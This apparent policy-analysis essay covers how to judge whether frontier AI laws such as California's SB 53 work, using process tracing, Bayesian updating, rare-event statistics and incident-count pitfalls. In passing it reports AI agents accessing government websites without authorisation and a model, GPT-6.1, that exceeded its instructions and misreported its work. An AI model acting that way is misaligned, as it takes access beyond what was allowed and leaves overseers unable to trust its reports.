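Political scientists use *process tracing* to explain a single case by looking for the traces that each possible explanation would have left. They have names for observations of different strength. An explanation must pass a *hoop test* to remain under consideration, but passing does little to confirm it. A *smoking gun* strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does little to refute it.

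Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, illustrates hoop tests and smoking guns with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse disappears and its trainer dies. Someone drugged a stable boy with opium hidden in curried mutton, and only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for the curry. Simpson, a suspect from outside the household, therefore fails a hoop test. Members of the household pass it, but passing does not prove that any of them is guilty. The trainer also had a surgical knife with him. If such a knife is extraordinary in a stable, it is a smoking gun for the theory that he meant to injure the horse. If it is only a little odd, it is a "straw in the wind", a clue that slightly favours one explanation. Collier warns against applying these categories rigidly, because a clue's category can depend on the investigator's background assumptions.

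In the table, the published framework is a hoop test. Its presence barely raises the legislator's confidence in the rule, but its absence would reduce that confidence from 0.30 to 0.08. If every large developer has published a framework, a supporter of the law can fairly say that the law has avoided an early failure, but not much more.

The delayed release is closer to a smoking gun, though a likelihood ratio of 6 still leaves plenty of doubt. To raise a probability from 0.30 to 0.95, an observation would have to be about 44 times as likely if the rule worked as if it didn't. The minutes in the table would meet that standard. They might show that managers approved a release and then withdrew approval when a lawyer pointed out that SB 53 required the company to follow its own framework. The World Bank's *Process Tracing Method in Program Evaluation* gives a similar example from an evaluation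 of the Bank's influence on a country's reforms. If distinctive wording from a Bank report reappears in the final reform document, and nobody else had proposed anything similar, coincidence is a very poor explanation.

Weak observations can add up, but only if they are independent. Developers publish their frameworks largely for the same reasons, so a tenth framework adds almost no evidence to the first nine. If the ten were independent, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.09, together they would raise the legislator's confidence from 0.30 to about 0.50.

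News coverage can mislead in a similar way. CBS News, Beaumont's *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* all quote Jain's statement about GPT-6.1. Someone who treated two of these articles as evidence of two separate delays would be 94% confident in the rule instead of 72%.

### Chains of uncertain steps

Even if each step in a rule's mechanism is likely, the whole sequence may not be. The duty to have a safety framework, for instance, prevents harm only if four things happen: a test detects the danger, the result reaches someone who can delay the release, that person delays it or orders safeguards, and the delay or safeguards stop someone who would otherwise have done harm.

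If each link has an 80% chance of holding and the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.41. For the whole chain to be 80% likely, each link would have to be about 95% likely. The legislator's prior of 0.30 is therefore compatible with each link being fairly likely, since four independent links at 74% each would produce it.

Confirming the early links raises the probability for the whole chain. It goes from 0.41 to 0.64 once she knows that the test detected the danger and that the result reached the right person, and to 0.80 if she also learns that this person delayed the release. It can't go higher without evidence about the fourth link, which lies outside the company and is the hardest to observe.

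The links may well not be independent, in which case the chain's probability is the product of each link's probability given that the earlier ones held. If all four depend on whether senior managers take safety seriously, they tend to hold or fail together. If they always do, the whole chain is as likely to hold as a single link, at 0.80. The chain is least likely to hold when no two links ever fail at the same time. Each then fails in a different 20% of cases, and the chain holds in only the remaining 20%. Something like this could happen if a very sensitive test catches every danger but raises so many false alarms that managers stop listening.

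Dependence also affects how much a legislator can learn from a single link. Suppose half of developers are committed to safety and have a 95% chance of completing each link, while the other half have a 65% chance. The average for each link is still 80%, but the chance that all four hold rises to about 50%. If the legislator sees a developer complete the first link, the probability for the whole chain rises to 62%, because the developer is now more likely to be a committed one. With independent links, the same observation would raise it from 41% to only 51%. This reasoning is weakest for the fourth link, because a careful developer can delay its own model but cannot prevent an attacker from using someone else's.

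A rule can also work in more than one way. A duty to report incidents might help by warning other companies or by creating deadline pressure. If each route had a 0.41 chance of working and the two were independent, the chance that at least one worked would be 0.65. Critics who multiply the probabilities of the steps along a single route can therefore underestimate a rule's chance of working.

### Whether the numbers are only guesses

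One objection is that the 0.30 and the 0.05 are made up, and that a result such as 0.72 gives a guess false authority. Evaluators take this seriously. The World Bank guidance uses Bayesian reasoning but advises against numerical probabilities in final reports unless evaluators can meaningfully quantify how likely they were to find the evidence. Otherwise, it suggests phrases such as "probably" and "very probably".

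Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, treat probabilities as rational degrees of belief given limited information. On this view, we can assign a probability to a law without having observed hundreds of similar ones, though that doesn't make any particular number right.

Changing the inputs is more useful because it shows which conclusions hold. The finding about published frameworks does. Even if only 70% of developers would publish one under a useless rule, learning that a developer had published one would raise the legislator's confidence from 0.30 to just 0.38. The finding about delays is much less reliable because it depends heavily on how often developers would delay a release anyway. If the probability of a delay under a useless rule is 0.15 instead of 0.05, a delay raises her confidence to 0.46 instead of 0.72. If that probability is 0.30,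 a delay should not change her confidence.

Two cases suggest that 0.05 is too low. According to ITPro, OpenAI declined to release an early GPT model in 2019, saying it was too dangerous. PhoneArena's *ChatGPT creator's next big thing is stuck in limbo* reports that in July 2025 the company postponed a model with publicly downloadable weights to run more safety tests. Both decisions came before Newsom signed SB 53 and before the European duties began to apply.

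Several things besides SB 53 could also explain the GPT-6.1 decision. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had accessed government websites without authorisation, and Beaumont notes that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is also a poor product. Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral". Under this much pressure, OpenAI might well have held the model back without any law. The decision is therefore good evidence that test results can stop a release, but much weaker evidence that SB 53 stopped this one.

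Writing the numbers down at least shows people where they disagree. Two legislators who start with probabilities of 0.10 and 0.50 will reach 0.40 and 0.86 after observing the same delayed release, even if they agree on the likelihood ratio of 6. More evidence of the same strength would bring them closer together. If they disagree about the 0.05, they could count how often developers delayed releases before the rules existed.

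### Developers control what outsiders see

A more serious objection is that developers choose most of what outsiders learn. They publish their frameworks, announce their delays and decide which outside testers to admit. For example, most of what the public knows about GPT-6.1 comes from the company that held it back.

A visible safety delay can be just as informative when developers keep some delays secret. Suppose they announce only half of their delays, whether or not the rule works. The probability of seeing one falls from 0.30 to 0.15 if the rule works and from 0.05 to 0.025 if it does not. The ratio is still 6, so an announced delay supports the rule as strongly as before. A year without an announcement is now weaker evidence against the rule, and lowers the legislator's confidence only to 0.27, because there may have been a delay she didn't hear about.

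The main problem arises when what developers disclose depends on whether the rule works. Under a rule that changes nothing, a developer might describe a commercial delay as a safety decision to avoid a stricter law. Announced safety delays would then be more common under a useless rule, and each would be weaker evidence that the rule works. The strength of the evidence depends on the developer's incentives and also on how much the disclosed action costs. Publishing another document costs a developer much less than holding back a flagship model while competitors release theirs.

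People also tend to hear about the delay and not about the releases that went ahead. Suppose the probabilities of 0.30 and 0.05 apply separately to each of twelve developers. The chance that at least one of them delays a release is 0.99 if the rule works and 0.46 if it is useless. News that "a developer" has delayed a release should therefore raise the legislator's confidence only to 0.48. If she then learns that the other eleven did not delay anything, her confidence should fall to about 0.08, because she would expect three or four delays if the rule worked. That figure is too low if some of the eleven had no alarming results to act on, but she cannot know that without seeing their test results.

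An evaluator who finds no trace of an expected step has to decide whether the step did not happen or the evidence was inaccessible. *Qualitative Methods*, a handbook chapter on policy evaluation, asks whether evaluators had full access to the record and whether their sources might have been hiding something. The World Bank guidance recommends checking interviews against other evidence, because the people involved have a stake in the result. For frontier AI, that could mean comparing a developer's account with those of outside testers and former employees, though testers often depend on the developer for access and former employees may have grievances.

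A legislature can reduce selective reporting by deciding in advance what developers must record. It could require them to log every test result above a set threshold and what they did in response, and to let an independent evaluator inspect the whole log. The evaluator would then see the alarming results that developers ignored as well as the ones they chose to announce. A log with twenty such results and no changed decisions would be far stronger evidence against the rule than a year without announcements.

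## What has been observed of frontier AI rules in operation

Researchers know a fair amount about the documents developers publish under frontier AI rules, but very little about whether those documents change anyone's decisions. Documents are the lowest of the four grades of mechanism evidence, though the only one outsiders can collect for nearly every developer.

### What the frameworks contain

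Twelve developers published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), scored all twelve against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored only 52%. Hardly any company put a number on the risk it would accept or named a capability at which it would pause development.

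These scores measure wording, and a developer could manage a danger well but describe it badly, or the reverse. Vague wording still matters under SB 53, because a company that never says when it would stop cannot break a promise to stop.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by academic researchers, measures how much developers disclose about the data, testing and use of their models. The average score fell to 40 out of 100 in the 2025 edition, from 58 a year earlier, though part of the fall may be because the compilers added companies and revised the indicators. That edition was published in December 2025, before SB 53 took effect, so it doesn't measure that law's effects. It does help in estimating what would have happened without the law. On this measure disclosure was getting worse, whereas supporters of voluntary transparency might have expected it to keep improving without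 legislation.

In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) devised a way to score and compare the AI policies of seven countries and the European Union on what the policies require and whether the responsible institutions are ready to carry them out. They state that their method does not estimate enforcement success or policy outcomes. In the 2026 International AI Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues looked at what companies do as well as what they write, and still considered the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain.

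### How developers revise their commitments

A published limit can restrain a manager only while it remains in the framework. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how developers change their commitments and how much of the change they disclose. The corpus covers the same twelve developers, seven of which had published at least two labelled versions of their frameworks. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

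A change counted as material if it altered what a commitment covered, what triggered it, who had to act, how strongly it bound them, what they had to disclose or what followed from a result. For each material change, Zhu asked whether someone who read only the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Some accounts gave both facts. Others named the commitment, or its general class, without giving the direction or substance of the change. The rest did not mention the change.

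Developers published some account of eight of the twelve revisions, which contained 392 material changes. They fully identified 140 of these changes, partly identified 134 and left out 118. The failure rate is 64% if partial mentions count as failures and 30% if only complete omissions do. xAI, the developer of Grok, made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them.

| Revision | Later version published | Material changes | Not fully identified (strict) | Omitted entirely (lenient) |
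|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | Before 2026 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | Before 2026 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Before 2026 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 2026 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 2026 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 2026 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 2026 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
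| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 2026 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold for AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" progress compared with 2020 to 2024. The next version kept "substantially accelerating" but dropped the 2x example and the dates, while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised to continue enabling external research and government access to its models. Its second version left only a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and OpenAI did not mention this change in any of the twelve items in its changelog.

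The 75% figure excludes 173 commitments that developers added, including 57 that Meta added in its 2026 revision. With these additions, weakenings make up just under half of all material changes to the companies' frameworks.

Developers also disclosed strengthenings more fully than weakenings. On the strict reading, they failed to fully identify 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight revisions with an account of the changes. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since people who write changelogs may be keener to describe what they have introduced.

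The coding deserves some caution. Claude models did the first pass. Zhu, who had written the codebook, then reviewed 244 of the 710 entries individually and spot-checked 45 others. Claude models also carried out the reliability checks, and no second person coded the data. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the twelve companies whose frameworks the models coded.

Two newer Claude models coded a sample of fifty entries. Their agreement with the final codes on how fully a company had announced a change was about 0.6 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. They mostly disagreed about whether an announcement was full or partial. Even so, their strict rates on the sample were 52% and 55%, against 58% under the final codes. The lenient figure depends more on Zhu's reading, because a re-examination of disputed entries moved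 84 of them from "omitted" to "partly identified". The rates also fall, to 49% and 20%, if whole sections of a framework are counted instead of single commitments. "Around half or more" is therefore a safer summary of the strict result than 64%.

A weaker commitment does not necessarily mean weaker safety. A company might delete a promise it never kept, or one its staff found useless, and go on testing its models as before. But the revisions do weaken one way a disclosure rule might work. A manager might hold back a model because she can't justify exceeding the company's published limit. If a colleague can loosen that limit without readers noticing, she no longer has that reason to hold the model back.

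### Whether the laws changed the documents

Much of this record is about voluntary documents. The corpus includes revisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each made before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, some of them before any of the rules existed. SB 53 now requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. The European Code requires a changelog that explains how and why the framework changed.

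Zhu compared revisions made before and after that January date. On the strict reading, developers failed to fully identify 60% of material changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. The two groups contain different companies, so the increase is not evidence that the law made disclosure worse. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both groups. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. The comparison does count against any claim that the duty produced a large and general improvement in its first months.

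Of the changes made before the date, 78% weakened a commitment, compared with 72% of those made after it. This doesn't support the worry that making frameworks enforceable by law would encourage companies to promise less, but eight revisions are too few to rule it out.

xAI's revision of June 2026 is a possible implementation failure. It included 44 material changes, 24 of which weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, and Zhu found no account of it of any kind. This does not establish a breach, since the statute leaves "material modification" undefined and an academic's coding is not a legal finding. It is, however, exactly the kind of case that an attorney general could resolve by asking the company for its justification.

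The clearest sign that SB 53 has had an effect is Anthropic's separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which commits the company to publish a changelog with justifications within thirty days of any material update. According to Zhu, this commitment follows the statute's language almost word for word. The match is close to conclusive evidence that the law influenced the document, but it does not show that the law influenced a decision about a model. The changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the descriptions against the texts.

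### What officials have received and done

California's officials should have better evidence than academics do. Under SB 53, large developers normally send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models every three months, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These summaries and companies' incident reports are evidence of activity, the second grade of mechanism evidence. If an alert led another developer to fix its system, that would be evidence of a changed decision.

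Outsiders can see almost none of this, because the statute exempts the incident reports, risk summaries and employ

ee reports from California's Public Records Act, according to the copy on the legal site Counsel Stack. Some secrecy is justified, since an incident report might describe a weakness that other attackers could use. The statute also requires officials to weigh trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before they pass reports on. But a citizen who wants to know whether the reporting duty works cannot find out even roughly how many reports the office has received.

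The first scheduled disclosure is the summary of incidents due in January. According to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, it goes to the legislature and covers the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. The statute calls for anonymised and aggregated information, so legislators may learn how many incidents there were, but they are unlikely to be able to trace one incident from its report to a warning and then to a repair at a second company.

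Employees could supply some of the missing evidence, because they know whether a test result changed a decision. SB 53 protects some of them, but Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. If fewer people can speak safely, a year without complaints is weaker evidence about conduct inside the companies.

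Two substantial reports on the law appeared in the autumn of 2026, and both cover its design more than its effects. Ziosi and her co-authors call SB 53 a critical first step. They describe important choices about how to carry it out: which companies it should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. They also say that California will need to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Reporting starts with this information, and every later warning depends on it. The writers know the field closely but are not detached from it, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

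John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute think tank, covers California, New York and Illinois. Bailey argues that mandated transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow, and that transparency holds developers to their safety commitments. The first argument is plausible, but the revisions that Zhu traced weaken the second. SB 53 holds a developer to the current text of its framework, which the developer can change if it publishes the new text with a reason.

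Newsom's effort to tighten the law began with an executive order on 18 September. The order asked experts to consider having independent organisations verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that developers file, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). It also sped up two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a system of independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The recommendations that resulted from the order, published in November, would make outside verification mandatory at every stage from training to deployment and widen the duty to report incidents.

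Defenders of SB 53 could cite this as a sign that the law is working as Ziosi and her co-authors expect, by generating evidence that improves later policy. It is weak support, because the same thing would be likely if the law had produced nothing useful. The executive order followed the attack on Hugging Face, which was publicly known and alarming enough to prompt new proposals by itself. However, the agency that wrote the recommendations consulted the Office of Emergency Services, whose staff may have drawn on confidential reports. The evidence would be much stronger if officials said which recommendations relied on information they would not have had without SB 53.

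In Europe, signatories to the Code must assess their frameworks at least once every twelve months and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. Zhu points out that the office can therefore calculate the rate of silent revision for every signatory. Holding the documents is evidence only of regulatory activity. If the office asked a provider about a deleted commitment and the provider restored it, that would be evidence of changed behaviour, though the change would be to a document and not to a model.

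Fines would be easier to observe, but the Commission gained the power to impose them only in August 2026. Even if it fined nobody in the first four months, that would hardly show whether providers were obeying the rules or officials were neglecting to enforce them, because investigations usually take longer. Court cases can reveal more because they sometimes make internal records public, as the lawsuit against OpenAI discussed in a later section might.

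### New York City's hiring law and the missing denominator

New York City has a longer record with a different kind of AI rule. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit of automated tools they use in hiring. They must also publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. In principle, anyone can check online whether an employer has done so.

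For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's early period, Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators examine 391 employers. Only 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice for applicants. These counts don't show how many employers broke the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An employer without an audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, or might be breaking it. The investigators could not tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

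It is not publicly known how many of the 391 had a duty to publish. If a tenth of them used covered tools, the 18 audits would mean a compliance rate of about 46%. If four-fifths did, the rate would be about 6%. A legislator might improve the law if the rate were 46% but start again if it were 6%, and the public evidence is consistent with both.

The New York State Comptroller's office later audited the city's enforcement of the law. It reported in December 2025 that the responsible city department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. This is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who don't know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The city's figure was low partly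 because of how its officials conducted their review, so it would have been misleading as evidence that employers obeyed the law.

Frontier AI rules avoid part of this problem because they cover a small number of well-known companies. Everyone knows roughly who should publish a framework, so a missing one is easy to notice. The problem remains for incidents, because a developer's staff first judge whether an event was a critical safety incident, much as employers judge whether their software counts as a hiring tool. If the report due in January lists three incidents, readers will not know whether only three met the definition. California could send its own reviewers to check a sample of companies' internal logs, similar to the Comptroller's check on audits.

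### How soon an audit goes out of date

Even a public audit describes a system only as it was on a particular date. New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested whether that is reasonable when the employer rents a language model that its provider can change at any time.

Facchini built a system in which language models read a start-up's pitch and a profile of its founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison kept the pitch the same but varied the founder's name and university to suggest differences in gender, origin and education. Models from five providers made these decisions in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, across 248,400 requests.

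By the second round, none of the four models from the first was still available in the same form. Providers had retired two, a third was no longer accessible by the route the audit had used, and the fourth kept its name but showed a significantly different pattern of bias. Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of such changes, so none covered the full year for which a New York audit can remain valid. In both cases where Facchini could check whether the provider had given the promised notice, it had not.

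The bias persisted when the models changed. Founders from elite universities received more money in all 16 test runs, a preference that Facchini attributes to language models as a class. In the model that kept its name, however, the advantage fell to about four-fifths of its original level. One successor model favoured elite founders when deciding whether to invest, but not when deciding how much. An investor relying on a year-old audit could therefore have been right that the bias existed but wrong about its size.

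Facchini distinguishes two ways an audit expires. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or withdraws the model behind a name. In *version drift*, the model stays the same but the provider changes how it is delivered, for example by altering safety filters or default settings. The user may see no sign of either. Facchini therefore recommends repeating the audit when the model changes and labelling every response with the version that produced it.

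These results come from investment decisions, so it would be a mistake to apply the rates directly to tests for catastrophic risk. An employer also may not know that its rented model has changed, whereas a frontier developer makes the changes itself. But regulators and outside testers are in much the same position as the employer. SB 53 already uses the kind of trigger Facchini recommends, requiring developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new or substantially modified model. This covers most product drift, but a series of small adjustments to filters or settings could still make an earlier safety test misleading, even if no single adjustment is "substantial".

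Illinois will instead require independent compliance audits on a fixed schedule, every year from 2028, according to Tam in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, so the first evidence about them is more than a year away. If models keep coming out as quickly as OpenAI moved from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, a yearly audit would span several of them. An audit of whether a company follows its own procedures should remain valid for longer than a test of one model, if the procedures stay the same.

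The auditor also needs to know what the procedures used to be. Zhu notes that someone who works only from the current framework accepts every unannounced change as the new baseline. A company could delete a commitment and later pass an audit against the remaining text. Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list each material change and its direction, in a form that readers can check against the text. A marked-up copy would also meet this requirement. Anthropic's marked-up copy of the revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 showed all five material changes, while the company's written summaries did not fully identify two of them.

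## What a demand for outcome evidence involves

Frameworks, test results and audits are evidence about what developers do. Researchers would need centuries to collect outcome evidence on the catastrophes that frontier AI rules target. The best-known calls for evidence-based AI policy are mostly for evidence that the risks are real, rather than outcome evidence.

### The harm that would have happened anyway

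A rule's effect is the difference between the harm that occurs while the rule is in force and the harm that would have occurred over the same period without it. Evaluators call the situation without the rule the *counterfactual*. Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so outcome evidence always includes an estimate of it.

*Outcome monitoring* is simpler. Officials count harms and compare the total with a target or with last year's. Suppose they count 40 intrusions by AI models in the year before a rule and 60 in the year after, a rise of 50%. The rule prevented 30 intrusions if more capable models would have caused 90 without it, and none if they would have caused 60 anyway, but the official figures are the same in both cases.

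Researchers have several ways to estimate the counterfactual, but most need more companies than frontier AI has. They could apply the rule to some developers at random, if a legislature allowed it. They could compare the change among developers under a rule with the change among the rest, though the same companies operate in most jurisdictions. They could also compare developers just above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, which have heavier duties, with those just below it, since the two groups may otherwise be alike. This method, called regression discontinuity, can work well with thousands of firms, but a study of frontier developers would probably find fewer than two near the threshold.

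### What to count

An evaluator of frontier AI rules could count four kinds of outcome:

- catastrophes, such as an attack that kills more than 50 people
- lesser incidents, such as a model's intrusion into another company's systems
- near misses, such as an attempted intrusion that the developer's controls stop
- measured hazards, such as how much a model helps volunteers to plan an attack in a test

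Catastrophes are the outcomes that matter most, but there is almost no data on them. Researchers can measure hazards in every new model, but they then have to assume that better test results mean fewer disasters. Near misses and lesser incidents provide more data than catastrophes and require a weaker assumption than test results do.

Regulators in other fields rarely have to choose so starkly between judging rules by their mechanisms and judging them by their outcomes. *Dark Speculation* (2025) gives the example of liver damage from a drug. Doctors can identify cases with laboratory tests and record them, and researchers can add them up until there are enough for statistical inference. Frontier AI may cause disasters that nobody has imagined yet, so evaluators can't be sure they have a complete list of outcomes to count. The safeguards are also new, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk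 Management* (2026) notes that many lack sustained evidence from use.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose developers have operated under a rule for ten developer-years (one developer for ten years, or ten developers for one) without a catastrophe. If each developer's yearly risk is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)¹⁰. The highest risk compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one that would have given it only a 5% chance:

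(1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 0.26

Ten developer-years without an incident are compatible with a yearly risk of up to about 26% per developer. Twelve developers would accumulate ten developer-years in ten months, slightly less time than SB 53 has been in force.

Surgeons face the same problem when they report an operation with no deaths so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that they put the upper limit on an event's probability at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without it, where *n* is above 30. Twelve developers would need about 25 years without a catastrophe, or 300 developer-years, to bring that limit down to 1% per developer-year.

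The 26% is an upper limit, not an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using such limits in decisions out of caution may backfire, and recommends combining the record with other available information. Someone who first treated every risk from 0 to 100% as equally likely would estimate about 8% after ten developer-years without a catastrophe. Someone whose earlier information was equivalent to seeing one catastrophe in a hundred developer-years would move only from 1% to 0.9%. With so little data, the estimate depends almost entirely on what people believed beforehand.

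Showing that a rule *reduced* the risk is much harder. Suppose it halves each developer's yearly risk from 1% to 0.5%. Researchers compare developers with and without the rule, accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of detecting the real one (80% "power"). The number of developer-years they need in each group is roughly:

*n* ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.005 × 0.995) ÷ (0.01 − 0.005)² ≈ 4,700

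The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With a dozen developers in each group, the study would take about 390 years, and about 70 catastrophes would occur during it, 47 in the group without the rule and 23 or 24 in the group with it. The table repeats the calculation for other outcomes, using illustrative rates.

| Outcome | Rate per developer without the rule | Rate with the rule | Developer-years needed in each group | Time with twelve developers in each group |
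|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, risk halved | 1% a year | 0.5% a year | 4,700 | 390 years |
| Catastrophe, risk cut by nine-tenths | 1% a year | 0.1% a year | 1,100 | 90 years |
| Serious incident, risk halved | 20% a year | 10% a year | 200 | 17 years |
| Near misses, number halved | 20 a year | 10 a year | 3 | 3 months |

These figures are probably too optimistic. They hold only if every developer-year carries the same independent risk, the groups differ only in the rule, and someone recognises each event and its cause. But developers use similar methods, so one flaw could affect several of them at once, and twelve developers then provide less information than twelve separate trials. Risk also changes as models become more capable, so a clean record for the models of 2026 is weak evidence about those of 2028 and even weaker evidence about those of the 2400s. Testing only for a reduction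 in risk, and not for an increase, would still require about 3,700 developer-years in each group.

A legislator can update her confidence in the rule a little each year, as she did when a developer delayed a release, without waiting for a statistically significant result. If a working rule cuts the yearly risk of a catastrophe at each of twelve developers from 1% to 0.5%, a year without one is about 1.06 times as likely if the rule works as if it doesn't. Such a year would raise her confidence from 0.30 to 0.31, which makes it slightly weaker evidence than one published framework. A year with at least one catastrophe would lower her confidence only to 0.18, because a working rule would still leave half the risk.

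### Why a working rule can raise the count

The last row of the table suggests that evaluators should count near misses, because three months of data might be enough. But they can only count the near misses that developers notice and report, and a reporting duty is supposed to make developers do more of both.

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of incidents combines at least three quantities. In simplified form:

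recorded incidents = amount of use × harm per use × share of harm recorded

Suppose that after a rule takes effect, use doubles, harm per use falls by 40%, and the share of incidents that are recorded rises from 10% to 30% because companies must now report them. Actual harm rises to 1.2 times its earlier level and recorded incidents rise to 3.6 times their earlier number, even though each use is safer.

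Their own trial shows how much a count can change for reasons other than a change in harm. They searched a public database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm. They found two entries for 2024, each describing one case, and twelve for 2025, with an estimated total of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Six of the twelve described individuals, who account for almost none of that total. Three others reported safety tests, and three were composite accounts, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. If OpenAI had not published that statement, the database would have recorded less harm even though users would have been no safer.

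Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, examined the national system through which staff in English hospitals report errors and near misses. Acute hospitals filed 66,931 reports between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013. The researchers attributed the growth to official emphasis on safety and to staff's willingness to report, not to a collapse in the quality of care. When they compared hospitals in 2011, they found no significant association between reporting rates and mortality. Hospitals filed more reports where staff said managers encouraged reporting, and fewer where staff said managers punished the people involved, though both correlations were weak. They concluded that nobody should use reporting rates to assess a hospital's safety.

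Outcome data is especially misleading when some companies can detect more incidents than others. American carmakers must report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems, but NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, warns that their ability to collect crash data remotely varies widely. Consumer Reports (2026) described two fatal crashes involving Ford's system. Ford learned of one from a social media post two weeks later and of the other when federal investigators called a month later. A carmaker with better monitoring would have reported both immediately and might have looked more dangerous. The regulator's figures also don't account for how many cars each company has on the road or how far they are driven, so, as the National Law Review noted, they cannot show which company is safer.

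AI companies that invest more in detection also find more violations, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), an analysis of AI insurance. Databases built from media coverage are also biased because public attention to AI produces more reports, while incidents that become routine attract fewer. A legislature that judged SB 53 by the number of reports would penalise the law for one of its intended effects, and developers would learn that they are better off not looking for problems.

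Mengesha and colleagues estimate harm and exposure separately and compare trends instead of levels. If reporters miss the same share of incidents every year, the error largely cancels out, but a new reporting law changes that share in the year an evaluator wants to study. They also suggest that safeguards are working when use grows and harm per use falls. Harm per use could also fall without any safeguards, for example because cautious people have started using a product that only enthusiasts used before. Their method improves outcome monitoring, but it does not show what would have happened without a given rule.

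A better measure would be independent of the developer's reports. Howell and colleagues could compare reporting with mortality because hospitals record deaths whether or not anyone files an incident report. For frontier AI, evaluators could count intrusions that the victims detected, or stolen models that turned up elsewhere. Such events are rarer than near misses, so collecting enough data would take longer, and some events would still go unnoticed.

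### Who asks for evidence of what

The best-known calls for evidence in AI policy date from the dispute over SB 1047 in 2024. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argued that "highly committal policy" should require a high standard of evidence about the risks. They wanted researchers to study *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. They also wanted policy to draw on knowledge of how to reduce risks, but they applied the high standard only to evidence of the risks.

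In the meantime, these seventeen researchers supported reporting of harmful events and said that transparency requirements for advanced models would help people analyse risk. SB 53 contains versions of both. The researchers also proposed a blueprint that would match possible developments, such as a new model capability, to policy responses. A legislature could use such a blueprint to decide when to act, even if it had no evidence that the action would help.

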